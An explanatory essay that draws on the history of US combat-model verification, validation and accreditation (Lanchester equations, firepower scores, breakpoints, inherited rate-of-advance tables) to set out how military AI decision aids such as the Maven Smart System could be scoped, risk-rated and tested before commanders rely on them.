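# What the Validation of Combat Models Teaches About Accrediting AI Decision Aids

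## Combat models, AI decision aids and what accreditation means

A combat model is a mathematical or computer representation of fighting. Defense ministries use combat models to estimate who would win a battle, how many soldiers each side would lose and how far a force would advance, and they draw on these estimates when they buy weapons, plan forces and train staffs. An AI decision aid is software that uses machine learning or a language model to recommend or rank options, such as targets or plans, for a person who decides. The person who receives advice from either rarely sees the assumptions behind it. The US Department of Defense has a formal procedure, called accreditation, for deciding whether officials may rely on a model for a given purpose. The procedure grew out of decades of complaints about combat models, and people who must now judge military AI tools can draw on that experience.

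### What a combat model is and who uses one

The simplest combat models fit on one line. The Lanchester equations, which the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, make each side's losses proportional to the size of the other side:

dB/dt = −r·R and dR/dt = −b·B

Here B and R are the numbers of Blue and Red soldiers still fighting. The fixed coefficients b and r are the numbers of opponents each Blue and Red soldier, respectively, puts out of action per day. Suppose both sides start with 1,000 soldiers, b is 0.02 and r is 0.01. Blue wins with about 707 soldiers left. If only b changes, to 0.008, Red wins with about 447 left. An analyst's finding that Blue wins therefore depends largely on the value of b, but a commander who hears only the result cannot tell that it does.

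Larger models add terrain, weapons, movement and supply, and most run as computer programs. *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991), a paper for the research organization RAND, defines a simulation as a model that follows the parts of a system as they interact over time. It also counts war games, in which human players make some or all of the key decisions, as models.

In 1973 the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, published an early review of the whole field, *Advantages And Limitations Of Computer Simulation In Decisionmaking*. The review used questionnaires about 132 of the roughly 450 models then active in the Defense Department, a sample that deliberately favored larger and more heavily used models. Contractors such as Boeing and RAND had built 55 percent of the sampled models, and military offices had built the rest. The average model cost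 about $277,000 and took 18 months to build, though one, called LEGION, took more than seven years.

Users of combat models wanted answers to concrete questions, such as what an armed helicopter is worth in support of ground troops, whether the country should build more defensive or more offensive missiles, and how many flights it takes to move a given cargo. Some respondents told GAO that the design features of an aircraft, or the weapons recommended for a ship, had been based on a model's output. Others had used models to evaluate force structures for the strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union. Training is the other large use. Davis and Blumenthal expected computer simulations to replace many field exercises, and thought that war games over linked computers might become the main way to train senior commanders.

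GAO also found that about 60 percent of the models descended directly from at least one earlier model. For about a third, nobody had independently checked the input data, and 45 percent had never had an independent review by professionals in operations research, the discipline that applies mathematics to decision-making.

An earlier GAO audit, of a Navy missile program called Condor, described two studies that compared the same pair of competing weapons. The Navy did one study, and a contractor that had developed part of one of the weapons did the other. The studies used the same basic input data and similar methods but reached opposite conclusions, because the two teams had made different assumptions about the targets, the enemy defenses, the attacking aircraft and their tactics.

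### Verification, validation and accreditation

The Department of Defense's current rules are in *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), usually cited as DoDI 5000.61. Its glossary defines verification as determining that a model and its data accurately represent "the developer's conceptual description and specifications." Validation is determining how accurately they represent the real world from the perspective of the specific intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose. Youngblood, Pace and colleagues (2000), in *Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, say more plainly that verification determines whether the builders built the simulation right, validation whether they built the right thing, and accreditation whether it suits a particular use.

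The designers of a phone app that predicts driving times might specify that it divide the length of each road on the route by the speed limit and add up the results. A programmer who checks the code against that specification is verifying the app, but the app can pass and still be useless at rush hour. Validating it requires comparing its predictions with the times of real drives. The predictions could be off by two minutes on Sunday mornings and by twenty-five on weekday evenings. Whoever is responsible for the consequences then decides whether to accredit the app for a particular use. A florist might accept it for planning Sunday deliveries, while an ambulance service with the same timings would refuse it for weekday dispatch.

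The log of timed drives is what the department calls a referent, a codified body of knowledge about what the model represents. A specific intended use is a written statement of the class of problem, how the user will apply the model, and the kind of output it will produce. The florist's could be "choosing departure times for Sunday deliveries inside the city, from one predicted duration per trip." Accreditation criteria are the standards that the model must meet for that use, such as an error under five minutes on nine trips in ten.

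Validation is defined for a specific use, so it must be reconsidered for each new use, even if the model's code hasn't changed. The department also asks its offices to match the effort to the importance and risk of the decision, so a model used in a minor study can receive less scrutiny than one used to decide on a missile purchase. Both need the same minimum record, which identifies the version of the model, the intended use, the sources and dates of the data, the assumptions and limitations, and the person or organization that made the accreditation decision.

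### How the rules came about

Auditors asked for something like this more than twenty years before the Defense Department required it. In February 1971 GAO reported that the department was spending over $250 million a year on computer simulations, war games and contract studies. Its 1973 review recommended that the Secretary of Defense adopt guidelines for reporting study results and require periodic, independent technical reviews of models.

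The Operations Research Society of America had already written suitable guidelines after a 1969 Senate debate over an antiballistic missile system, in which eminent experts used operations research to reach contradictory conclusions. A committee of the society traced the contradictions to different assumptions about enemy capabilities, weapon yields and target vulnerability, differences that had not been evident during the debate. The department told GAO that it agreed with the general idea but considered its existing directives adequate and saw no need for further reporting requirements.

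GAO published another critical review in 1980. Eleven years later, Davis and Blumenthal wrote that many of the department's models still stood on a "base of sand." They did not want a central office to accredit models, because they expected this to produce "bureaucratic mischief." They thought the office that sponsors a study has to judge whether a model suits it.

The Department of Defense opened a Defense Modeling and Simulation Office in June 1991 and issued Directive 5000.59 in January 1994. According to Youngblood and colleagues, the directive required the military services and defense agencies to set up their own procedures for verification, validation and accreditation. It also required accreditation for models that supported major decision-making bodies or joint training. The first version of DoD Instruction 5000.61, dated April 29, 1996, put the policy into effect.

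The department has reissued the instruction three times, and its scope has grown. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation (M&S) Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A)* (2003) still required accreditation only for models used in major decision processes, such as planning and budgeting, and in joint training and exercises. Each service or agency made its own rule for everything else. The organization that used a model's results also accredited it, which was close to what Davis and Blumenthal had wanted. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation (M&S) Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A)* (2009) extended the requirement to all models that support the department's processes, products and decisions, each "for an intended use." The 2024 version changed the phrase to "a specific intended use." Its glossary, unlike the 2009 one, has entries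 that set out what a statement of intended use must contain and define a referent.

The 2024 instruction does not use the term "artificial intelligence", but it defines a model very broadly, as any "physical, mathematical, or otherwise logical representation" of a thing, an event, a system or a process. A neural network that has learned to tell a missile launcher from a truck seems to fit. The Government Accountability Office's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the same definition beneath a chart of the department's AI activities.

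### What an AI decision aid does: the Maven Smart System

Defense officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. A use case is a specific scenario in which the department uses AI, so the figure is not a count of programs or pieces of software. It came from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which now uses the initials SIO, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

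Maven is the best known of the department's AI tools. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, an effort to have computers search drone footage for possible targets. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the wider Maven program from the Maven Smart System, the software platform that commanders and their staffs use.

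The platform first gathers data, including drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. Human analysts are responsible for reviewing these labels. A recommendation algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other units that could make the strike, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike and watches the result in the same interface.

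Language models came later. They let a user ask questions in ordinary English. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the system can draft summaries of intelligence reports and possible courses of action, the candidate plans that a staff compares before a commander chooses one (*'Insatiable appetite' for AI*).

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders can have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, it can process the damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. From late 2024, the system used Anthropic's Claude as its language model. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the department raised the number of AI vendors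 on its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

The war with Iran showed how much the military now uses Maven. Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign, began on February 28, 2026. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use of the system rose 89 percent month to month, and that daily use at one point reached about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, according to a defense official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

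Some of the claims about speed need careful reading. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. Kane and Chaudhry put the tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion, which is a much smaller gain over a more definite baseline. Neither figure measures how many of the targets struck were the right ones, and one strike on the first day hit a girls' school in Minab. Steven Feldstein, a former US official interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), thinks leaders have mistaken speed and scale for victory.

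### Where the two kinds of tool meet and where they part

In 1991, Davis and Blumenthal worried about the quality of models partly because computerized decision aids were becoming critical to command and control. They wrote that most of the displays commanders relied on reflected implicit models, "since it is models that dictate what information one wants to see." Aids that helped a senior commander find or compare courses of action were still primitive then, but Maven's users now have such aids.

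The Lanchester coefficient b includes someone's judgment of how well soldiers shoot. A ranked list of targets also depends on judgments, such as what makes a target important and how far to trust an old photograph. The commander sees the winning force or the ranked list, rather than the judgments behind it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged," and that AI that merely copies current military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

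An accreditor cannot assess an AI aid in the same way as a combat model. An analyst who chooses a coefficient for a combat model can write down where it came from. A machine-learning system learns its parameters, often millions or billions of them, from training data, and few have a meaning on their own that a reviewer could look up. The inherited assumptions are more likely to lie in the choice of data, the labels people gave it and the goal the developers set for training.

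AI aids also change faster than combat models. The modelers in GAO's survey usually updated theirs once a year. Kane and Chaudhry point out that generative models do many tasks and change constantly, so it isn't enough to test them once and then leave them in service. Department policy now calls for new models within 30 days of their release. An accreditation that names one version and one use therefore goes out of date quickly.

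AI decision aids can also leave less time between the answer and the decision. A study of weapon mixes passed through analysts, a report and often a briefing, and somebody could object at each stage. Davis and Blumenthal thought that small teams who knew a model's limits could work around them, but that the danger of serious error grew enormously once people who had no part in building a model used it as a black box. Nearly all of Maven's 100,000 users must be in that position, and some of them have only minutes to decide.

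AI tools may be easier to check than combat models in one respect. GAO judged that predictions about a war nobody has fought remain essentially unverifiable, but an analyst can often test an AI tool's claim that a launcher stands in a certain field by looking again. That advantage mostly disappears when the tool recommends a course of action, because nobody finds out what would have happened under the plan the commander rejected.

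## Stating the use and the standard the tool must meet

An accreditor starts by writing down what the staff will ask an AI aid for, because that determines whether anyone can check its answers. David Cook, a computer scientist who helped verify and validate models of the Airborne Laser, an aircraft-mounted weapon, described the practice to Muehlhauser in *David Cook on the VV&A process*. The head of an organization signs a letter approving a model for listed purposes, with any special conditions and limitations. A model might represent a laser beam in the upper atmosphere accurately by day but not at night, because temperature affects how the beam travels. A letter that simply approved "the laser model" would wrongly cover its use at night.

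Cook also told a second-hand story that instructors use in many simulation classes. A model used an aircraft's weight and altitude, the temperature and the humidity to calculate how much runway the aircraft needed. The takeoff was then delayed by several hours. The aircraft carried more fuel than the crew had estimated, the day had grown hotter, and an inexperienced pilot advanced the throttle too slowly. The aircraft overshot the runway. The model was accurate, but the crew relied on its answer after the conditions had changed.

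Accreditation is for a particular use, so one office cannot simply adopt another's decision. The Department of Defense's *Key Concepts of VV&A* (2001) treats an earlier decision as important evidence for anyone with a similar purpose. It also advises more testing for a new and untried simulation than for one with a long history of comparable uses.

### A good and a bad statement of use

Hall and Turner (2025), in *Are Training Models and Simulations Credible?*, describe how a Navy aviation center writes these statements. They warn against entries such as "I need a missile flyout model" (a model of a missile's flight). They say the program should state which trajectories it needs, under what conditions and in how much detail. Their format covers the same three points as the department's definition of a specific intended use, but lists each output separately.

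For an AI aid that ranks courses of action, a bad statement would be:

> The tool will help commanders choose the best course of action.

"Best" could mean fastest or least costly in lives, and the sentence covers every kind of operation from a supply run to an invasion. No test result could show that the tool had failed. A better statement, for an invented brigade, would be:

> Brigade logistics planners will use version 3.2 of the tool to rank three to five plans they have written for moving supplies by road. The tool will use road and vehicle data less than 24 hours old to estimate the hours and fuel each plan requires, and will rank the plans by hours. Planners will use the ranking to decide which plan to examine first, and will have at least two hours to examine them all. The tool will not estimate enemy action or casualties, and planners will not reject a plan because of its rank.

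The brigade can test this statement of use by driving some of the routes and measuring the time and fuel, though a vendor would probably prefer a broader one. The statement also covers how people use the answer, so a commander who picks the top plan without reading the others has gone outside the accreditation.

### Why nobody can validate most predictions about combat

The better statement leaves out the enemy because nobody could show that the tool predicts what the enemy will do. Two RAND analysts, Hodges and Dewar, in *Is it you or your model talking?* (1992), set out when such a demonstration is possible. DeCarolis, Hunter and Sreepathi (2020), in *The Case for Repeatable Analysis with Energy Economy Optimization Models*, list the four conditions that a situation must meet:

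1. Analysts can observe and measure it.
2. Its structure stays constant over time.
3. It stays constant when conditions that the model leaves out vary.
4. Analysts can collect ample data for testing the model's predictions.

DeCarolis and his co-authors found that long-range energy models fail the first three. A 30-year forecast, for example, takes 30 years to check. Combat models fail them too. Analysts cannot observe a future war, and armies change their weapons and tactics between wars and during them. Morale, surprise and political decisions can decide a battle even when the model omits them. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, described most of the existing data as "spotty, badly collected, and of debatable relevance."

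Some parts of combat do meet the four conditions. Cook pointed out that in the Civil War anyone could validate a table of artillery ranges by loading a cannon and firing it. An AI tool that recognizes missile launchers in photographs comes close to meeting them, since analysts can check thousands of its answers, at least until the enemy covers the launchers with something new. A forecast of which plan will defeat the enemy meets none of the conditions.

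The Dupuy Institute's *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (2017) is less pessimistic. It concedes that history cannot predict wars fought with different weapons, but holds that history contains more accurate information about real combat than any other source, and that its patterns are "unmistakable and consistent". The claim about accuracy is hard to dispute, but the claim about patterns is weaker than it looks, because the same text advises readers to suspect that inconsistent examples are poor or false history. Readers who follow that advice will discard some of the cases that could have shown a pattern to be wrong.

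### What a tool can do without predicting well

A tool that nobody can validate as a predictor may still be useful. Hodges called a model "bad" if data contradict it, if it is grossly implausible in something it is supposed to represent, or if it is pure conjecture. He thought most combat models were bad in at least one of these ways. He listed six legitimate uses for such models, and an accreditor could approve an AI aid for most of them without proof that it predicts well.

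The simplest use is bookkeeping. A RAND program called DRIVE, which scheduled repairs for Air Force depots, also displayed where the broken and usable parts were, and the display would have helped even managers who ignored the schedule. An accreditor could approve an AI aid for condensing reports after comparing its summaries with the originals. Hodges limited this use to a model's input data. By the same reasoning, a summary that also predicts what the enemy will do next is a forecast and needs a different justification.

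Hodges also uses DRIVE as an example of a bad model inside an automatic management system. Its schedules relied on a model of part failures that decades of data contradicted, yet early results at one depot suggested that it scheduled repairs as advertised. In his view, the false model doesn't matter if somebody can independently measure the whole system's performance in conditions close to actual use. An AI aid that assigns incoming images to analysts could be accredited this way, but one that assigns aircraft to strikes could hardly be accredited this way before a war. Hodges added that nobody should test such a system by treating its own model as true, because that is the easiest possible test. Developers who train a planning aid in a simulator and then score it in the same simulator make this mistake.

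A bad model can also support what Hodges called an a fortiori argument. In the combat simulation JANUS, new weapons work as advertised and nothing goes wrong by accident. If an exotic weapon does badly there, it will do worse in a real battle, so an analyst can use JANUS to reject the weapon, though not to justify buying it. Similarly, a planner could use an aid to reject plans that run out of fuel even when the aid assumes that every road is open and every truck works. The accreditor would have to confirm that all the aid's assumptions favor the plan. That is feasible for a simple fuel calculator but probably not for a language model, whose errors can go in either direction.

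Most proposed uses of AI in planning are aids to thinking. Hodges described a RAND spreadsheet that suggested to Air Force staffs how they might redistribute supplies in wartime. The planners judged each suggestion using knowledge the spreadsheet did not contain. An accreditor could approve an AI aid for proposing plans if planners judged its suggestions in the same way, with no evidence that the plans would win. The standard is how many good ideas the staff gets for the time and money it spends. Hodges thought combat models might do badly by that standard. He suggested, half seriously, that his 15-year-old nephew could fill in the numbers on blank briefing charts and researchers could keep the charts they found a plausible explanation for.

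Hodges sets a strict condition for this use: "A bad model can suggest, but it cannot reveal truth." If an aid proposes a plan and displays an 80 percent chance of success beside it, the number means nothing without separate support, and the developers should remove it. A ranking of plans by likelihood of victory has the same defect, even without numbers.

A tool used to sell an idea has to meet an even lower standard. An architect's scale model only has to show what the building will look like, and an AI aid could animate a plan that the commander has already chosen for other reasons. The presenter has to say that the animation is not evidence that the plan will work.

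Training sometimes benefits from deliberate inaccuracy. At the Army's National Training Center, the force playing the Soviet enemy had unrealistic advantages, such as knowing the ground, so that visiting brigades would be punished for their mistakes. An accreditor could approve a language model to play the enemy in staff exercises if the staffs plan better afterward. But accuracy matters when trainees learn facts from the tool. Hall and Turner give the example of a simulator for missile crews. If the simulated missile's range is too long, the crew may later fire at targets out of range, and if it is too short, they may hold fire on targets they could hit.

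### How the stakes determine the evidence

A statement of use does not settle how much proof to demand. The Joint Accreditation Support Activity, an office that helped all the US military services accredit models, developed a method for deciding this. Smith, Elele and colleagues, in *Applying Risk-Based M&S VV&A Techniques to Test and Laboratory Facilities*, give its basic formula:

Risk = impact level × probability of occurrence

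People can rarely put reliable numbers on either factor. The accreditor therefore lists the possible errors for each use and assigns each error one of five levels of impact and a rough level of likelihood. A table adapted from the military's system-safety standard converts each combination into a rating of low, moderate or high. For instance, an improbable error with a critical impact is rated moderate. The overall rating is the worst one across all the errors and uses, and a higher rating requires more evidence.

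A program can lower the risk by relying less on the tool or by gathering more evidence about it. A wrong answer does less harm if a second source also informs the decision, and testing and outside review make an undetected wrong answer less likely.

Suppose an accreditor wants to be 95 percent sure that a tool makes serious errors in fewer than one answer in 20. Testing 59 cases without finding a serious error is enough, because a tool with a true error rate of 5 percent would produce that result less than 5 percent of the time (0.95^59). For a limit of one answer in 1,000, the accreditor needs about 3,000 cases without a serious error. Both figures assume that the test cases are independent and resemble those in actual use.

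The ratings below are illustrative and apply to one AI aid with three uses.

| Use | Possible error | Impact | Likelihood before testing | Risk | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | Omits or invents a fact | Minor, if analysts have time to open the reports | Occasional | Low | 59 summaries in a row without a serious error |
| Proposing plans | Offers a plan that the force cannot supply | Serious: the staff loses hours | Probable | Moderate | Trials of staffs with and without the aid, and review by outside logisticians |
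| Ranking targets | Puts a school high on the list | Catastrophic: civilians die | Unknown, so assume probable | High | About 3,000 checked cases, outside review of the data and ranking rules, and separate confirmation of every target |

The ratings depend on how people use the output. An omission in a summary could be as deadly as a bad target list if a commander has five minutes and no access to the original reports, or if the software feeds its summaries directly into the target ranking. Test cases can't settle everything about that ranking. Analysts can check whether a building houses a radar, but a commander has to approve the judgment of how much a radar matters compared with a bridge.

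In practice, the ratings can reflect gaps in paperwork more than the rate of error. Smith and colleagues assessed a Navy laboratory that tests a device for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. They rated the clarity of the intended use and the input data as low risk. They rated five other characteristics as moderate, largely because the laboratory had no design documents, no detailed records of past results and no outside reviewers. Nobody had estimated how often the laboratory got an answer wrong. The moderate ratings meant that the evidence was incomplete, and they will often mean the same for a new AI tool.

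### Fixing the criteria before the test

Hall and Turner work from the statement of use to requirements, then to acceptability criteria, then to the measurements that will show whether the tool meets them. They group the requirements under capability, accuracy and usability, and subdivide these into ten characteristics, four fewer than the credibility factors that GAO's auditors once listed. For the brigade's road-movement aid, the criteria could be:

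- **Capability:** the aid handles every vehicle type and road class in the brigade's area.
- **Accuracy:** its estimate of hours is within 15 percent of the measured time, in either direction, on at least 90 of 100 practice drives that the developers have not seen.
- **Usability:** after two hours of training, at least 18 of 20 planners can name the factors that the ranking leaves out.

The accreditor should write down these numbers, including the number of drives, before anyone sees a result, because people who choose the standard afterward can always find one that the tool has met. Hodges noticed something similar among combat modelers, who usually checked whether the output looked reasonable and changed the model if it didn't. The output of a model adjusted this way will look reasonable whether or not the model is right. The number of drives matters because an aid that is accurate 70 percent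 of the time would still get nine or more out of ten right about 15 percent of the time, but would almost never get 90 or more out of 100 right.

Hall and Turner's own sample criteria are open to this complaint, because they require outputs of "sufficient fidelity and accuracy" and leave experts to decide what is sufficient. Smith and colleagues explain that this is common because test data seldom cover all the outputs a program uses. Expert judgment may then be unavoidable, but the experts can still write down beforehand which answers they would reject.

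### Whether a general-purpose model has a use to state

A language model will attempt almost any request, so an officer given one to summarize reports can also ask it which town to attack. One objection to stating a use, therefore, is that the statement describes only what the buyer intended, and that the tool has no bounded use anyone could test.

Defense analysts have seen the ambition to build a general-purpose tool before. Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, told a fictional story about a combat simulation meant to cover every contingency. It grew to several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs, few people could run it, and it eventually failed because of its size and complexity. Bankes recommended designing each model around a specific question. The National Academies' *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior*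 (1998) similarly found no general-purpose model of human thinking that a developer could put directly into any simulation, and called for tailoring models to users' needs. Language models have weakened the practical side of this argument, since one model now does many tasks well and is easy to use, but they have not made it easier to test every possible request.

The usual reply is that the accreditor should assess the deployed configuration, meaning a particular model version with its standing instructions, the documents it can search, the software it can operate, the people who have access and the task they may give it. The Department of Defense already has a comparable arrangement for shared models. Its 2024 instruction recognizes "general-use" representations, such as terrain, that many simulations share. One office can validate the shared representation, but each user still needs a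 separate accreditation.

The reply works as far as the software enforces the bounds. A summarizer has a bounded use if it accepts only a folder of reports, returns text with a link to the source of each statement, and has no chat window. Putting the same model behind an open text box removes those bounds, even if a policy memo tells people to use it only for summaries. Even the bounded summarizer will receive reports unlike any in its tests. *Validation for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Sitterle, Collopy and Petrillo, 2019) contrasts systems that handle narrow tasks in a defined environment, and behave predictably, with those that handle novel situations and may not. A tightly configured language model falls somewhere between the two. An accreditor could reasonably approve an open text box at most as Hodges's aid to thinking, and only for people who have the time and knowledge to reject its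 suggestions.

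## How combat models came to run on inherited numbers

Once accreditors have settled what a tool is for, they need to find out where its numbers came from. Combat modelers often could not say, because they had taken many of their numbers from old manuals, from other models, or from officers who left no record of their reasoning. An inherited assumption is a number, rule or judgment that people carry over without checking that it holds for the present use. It may still be right, but nobody can tell whether it suits a new use without knowing what its author measured.

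### Lanchester's two laws

Lanchester wrote one pair of equations for aimed fire and another for area fire. In aimed fire, each soldier shoots at an individual enemy and picks another after putting that one out of action. This gives the equations of the battle between Blue and Red, with A and B now standing for the numbers still fighting:

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

The attrition coefficients α and β are the daily losses that one A soldier and one B soldier inflict. Low (1981), in *Theater-Level Gaming and Analysis Workshop for Force Planning*, describes how later researchers split these coefficients into factors for the weapon and for how troops use it. For example, a soldier who fires 20 aimed shots a day, hits with one in 500 and disables an enemy with half of those hits has a coefficient of 20 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.02.

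Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves αA dA = βB dB. Integrating from the starting strengths A₀ and B₀ gives the square law:

α(A₀² − A²) = β(B₀² − B²)

The side with the larger product of effectiveness per soldier and the square of its size wins, so doubling a force's size helps it as much as making each soldier four times as effective.

In area fire, soldiers shoot into a field or a wood where they know the enemy to be but cannot see anyone in particular. A shell hits more people if more people are there, so each side's losses also depend on its own numbers:

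dA/dt = −β′AB and dB/dt = −α′AB

Here α′ is the fraction of B's remaining force that one A soldier puts out of action per day. Its unit differs from that of α, so an analyst cannot simply move a coefficient from one pair of equations to the other. The same division now gives the linear law:

α′(A₀ − A) = β′(B₀ − B)

Suppose A has 1,000 soldiers and B has 800, and each B soldier is 1.3 times as effective. Only the ratio of the coefficients affects who wins, so we can set A's to 1 and B's to 1.3. Under the square law, 1,000² − 1.3 × 800² = 168,000, so A wins with √168,000, or about 410, soldiers left. Under the linear law, 1,000 − 1.3 × 800 = −40, so B wins with 40 ÷ 1.3, or about 31, soldiers left. If the ratio rises to 1.8, B wins under both laws.

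| Effectiveness of a B soldier relative to an A soldier | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | A wins, about 410 left | B wins, about 31 left |
| 1.8 | B wins, about 291 left | B wins, about 244 left |

B starts to win at a ratio of 1.25 under the linear law and about 1.56 under the square law. An analyst who knows only that the ratio is between 1.2 and 1.6 cannot tell which side would win under either law.

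The choice of which Lanchester law to use is as much an assumption as the coefficient, and a large battle usually contains both aimed and area fire. According to Low, analysts had already used Lanchester's equations to model a whole air and ground campaign by about 1953. Later attempts to fit the equations to real battles had mixed results.

### Firepower scores

Lanchester's original equations treat all the soldiers on a side as identical. A real division has rifles, mortars, tanks and howitzers, so a modeler who wants one number for its strength must decide how many rifles a tank is worth.

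Low traces the practice to war games that officers played by hand on maps. The people running the games needed a value for each weapon, and officers with combat experience supplied one. Around 1968 analysts replaced these estimates with formulas. For a weapon that fires explosive shells at troops, they multiplied the lethal area of one shell by the number of shells the Army expected the weapon to fire in a day. For an antitank weapon, they multiplied the chance that a hit destroys the target by a factor for range and by the number of rounds the weapon was expected to fire in a day. Rifles fitted neither formula, so some analysts gave bullets an "equivalent lethal area", and others scaled rifles by how many casualties small arms had caused in the past relative to mortars and artillery.

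The lethal areas came mostly from ballistics tests, so part of each score was measured, but the expected ammunition was a planning figure. A later system, WEI/WUV, openly reintroduced judgment by using weights that a panel of experts settled through repeated rounds of polling.

The modeler calculates a force's strength by multiplying each weapon type's score by the number of those weapons and adding the results. With illustrative scores of 1 for a rifle, 6 for a machine gun and 100 for a tank, a force of 500 rifles, 20 machine guns and 10 tanks has an index of 500 + 120 + 1,000 = 1,620. A 10 percent loss, or 162 points, could be one tank and 62 rifles, or 162 rifles and no tanks. Both leave the same index, so somebody has to supply a rule for dividing losses among weapon types. A planner who uses the model to decide how many spare tanks to buy is relying on that rule.

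GAO's *Models, Data, And War* (1980) lists other problems. Adding scores ignores the help that weapons give each other, since two tanks fighting together should achieve more than two fighting separately. The scores also depend on assumptions about who shoots at whom, so a force's index calculated against an enemy with many tanks may be badly wrong against one made up mostly of infantry. The ammunition figures could also have been circular. Expected ammunition use is an ingredient of the scores, and the Army estimated how much ammunition each type of weapon would use with CEM, a model that itself ran on firepower scores. GAO doesn't report that anyone fed the results back into the scores, but the method would have allowed it.

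The scores mattered for policy because they favored heavy weapons. Davis and Blumenthal complained that light infantry divisions always did badly in studies that used the scores, although more detailed analysis with realistic terrain could show that these divisions were highly cost-effective for certain missions. Davis (2010), in *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, recalled that between 1978 and 1980 many analysts had recommended eliminating light divisions because mechanized ones did better in simulated wars in central Europe. Davis and Blumenthal also wrote that one might look for a documented basis for the division scores then in use and find none, and that no organization was responsible for providing one.

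### Breakpoints

The worked battle above continues until one side has nobody left. Real units stop fighting sooner, so most combat models include a breakpoint, the level of losses at which a unit gives up its attack or its defense.

Changing a breakpoint, the level of losses at which a side gives up, can change who wins a simulated battle, just as changing a coefficient can. Suppose the square law applies with a ratio of 1.3, and each side gives up after losing 30 percent of its soldiers. B reaches its limit first, and A wins with about 759 soldiers left. If only A's breakpoint changes, to 20 percent, A gives up first, while B still has about 603 of its 800 soldiers.

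The Army has used loss thresholds for decades. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Breakpoints in U.S. Army Doctrine*, an enemy unit counts as suppressed after losing 3 percent of its people or equipment, neutralized after 10 percent and destroyed after 30 percent. The Institute could not find the source of these figures or the method behind them.

Dorothy Clark had looked for such a threshold in 1954, in a study for the Operations Research Office, a Johns Hopkins University organization that worked for the Army. She found that infantry battalions differed too much for any single casualty percentage to mark the point at which they broke. The Dupuy Institute counts only two studies of breakpoints since 1954, and says both suggest that units seldom break because of casualties alone. Casualties may still contribute, along with factors such as surprise or an exposed flank. The percentages may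 have lasted because programmers need a number to put in their code, and even an unexplained 30 percent meets that need, while Clark's finding does not.

### How a rate of advance lost its history

In 1954, a field office of the same Johns Hopkins organization published two short papers with tables of how fast troops advance, compiled by Colonel A. D. Hulse and Lieutenant Colonel N. W. Parsons. Combat models used these tables long afterward. GAO reprinted an abridged history of the tables, written in 1972 by the Research Analysis Corporation, a defense research organization. The history is detailed enough to trace one entry from the original paper toward a computer model.

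In Hulse's table, armored battalions advance 15 to 20 miles a day in open country against moderate resistance. He based his rates on 20 advances by American armored forces in Italy, France, Belgium and Germany during the Second World War. Parsons used 32 infantry attacks, three on Guadalcanal and the rest in Europe. Their two tables contained 50 ranges, so the officers had about one battle for each range. All the attacks had succeeded, and Parsons noted that he had left out many unsuccessful ones by the same units. Hulse proposed his rates for use in map maneuvers and warned that enemy aircraft had hardly interfered with the advances he studied.

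In 1957 the Continental Army Command reprinted the tables in a war-gaming handbook, crediting both officers. The handbook added hourly rates, assuming that troops move for 14 hours a day, which turns 15 to 20 miles a day into about 1,900 to 2,500 yards an hour. It also changed the headings. Hulse and Parsons had sorted their cases by how hard the enemy resisted, and had added in parentheses that moderate resistance went with a force ratio of roughly four attackers to one defender. The handbook made the ratio the main heading and put the resistance in parentheses.

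A second handbook, in 1958, dropped the daily rates and kept the hourly ones without mentioning the 14-hour day. It also replaced "battalions" with "units". The Army War College's manual of 1959–60 cited no source. It expanded 30 ranges into 720 exact rates, mostly by interpolating linearly between the limits of the old ranges, and its tables omitted unit size altogether.

The Research Analysis Corporation then used the War College's manual for a 1963 game called Quick Game, whose designer believed that the rates applied to whole divisions. To get miles per day, he multiplied the hourly rates by the number of hours troops move in a day. He took the hours from an analysis of the Korean War that survived only in a colleague's unpublished notes and, according to a later review, covered just two campaigns. For an attack at four to one against a prepared position, the figure was 7.2 hours. If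 nothing else had changed, Hulse's 15 miles, divided by 14 hours in 1957 and multiplied by 7.2 in 1963, would have become 7.7 miles. He also multiplied each rate by the attacker's chance of success, so the new table showed an average over wins and defeats instead of how far a winning force moves, as the original tables had.

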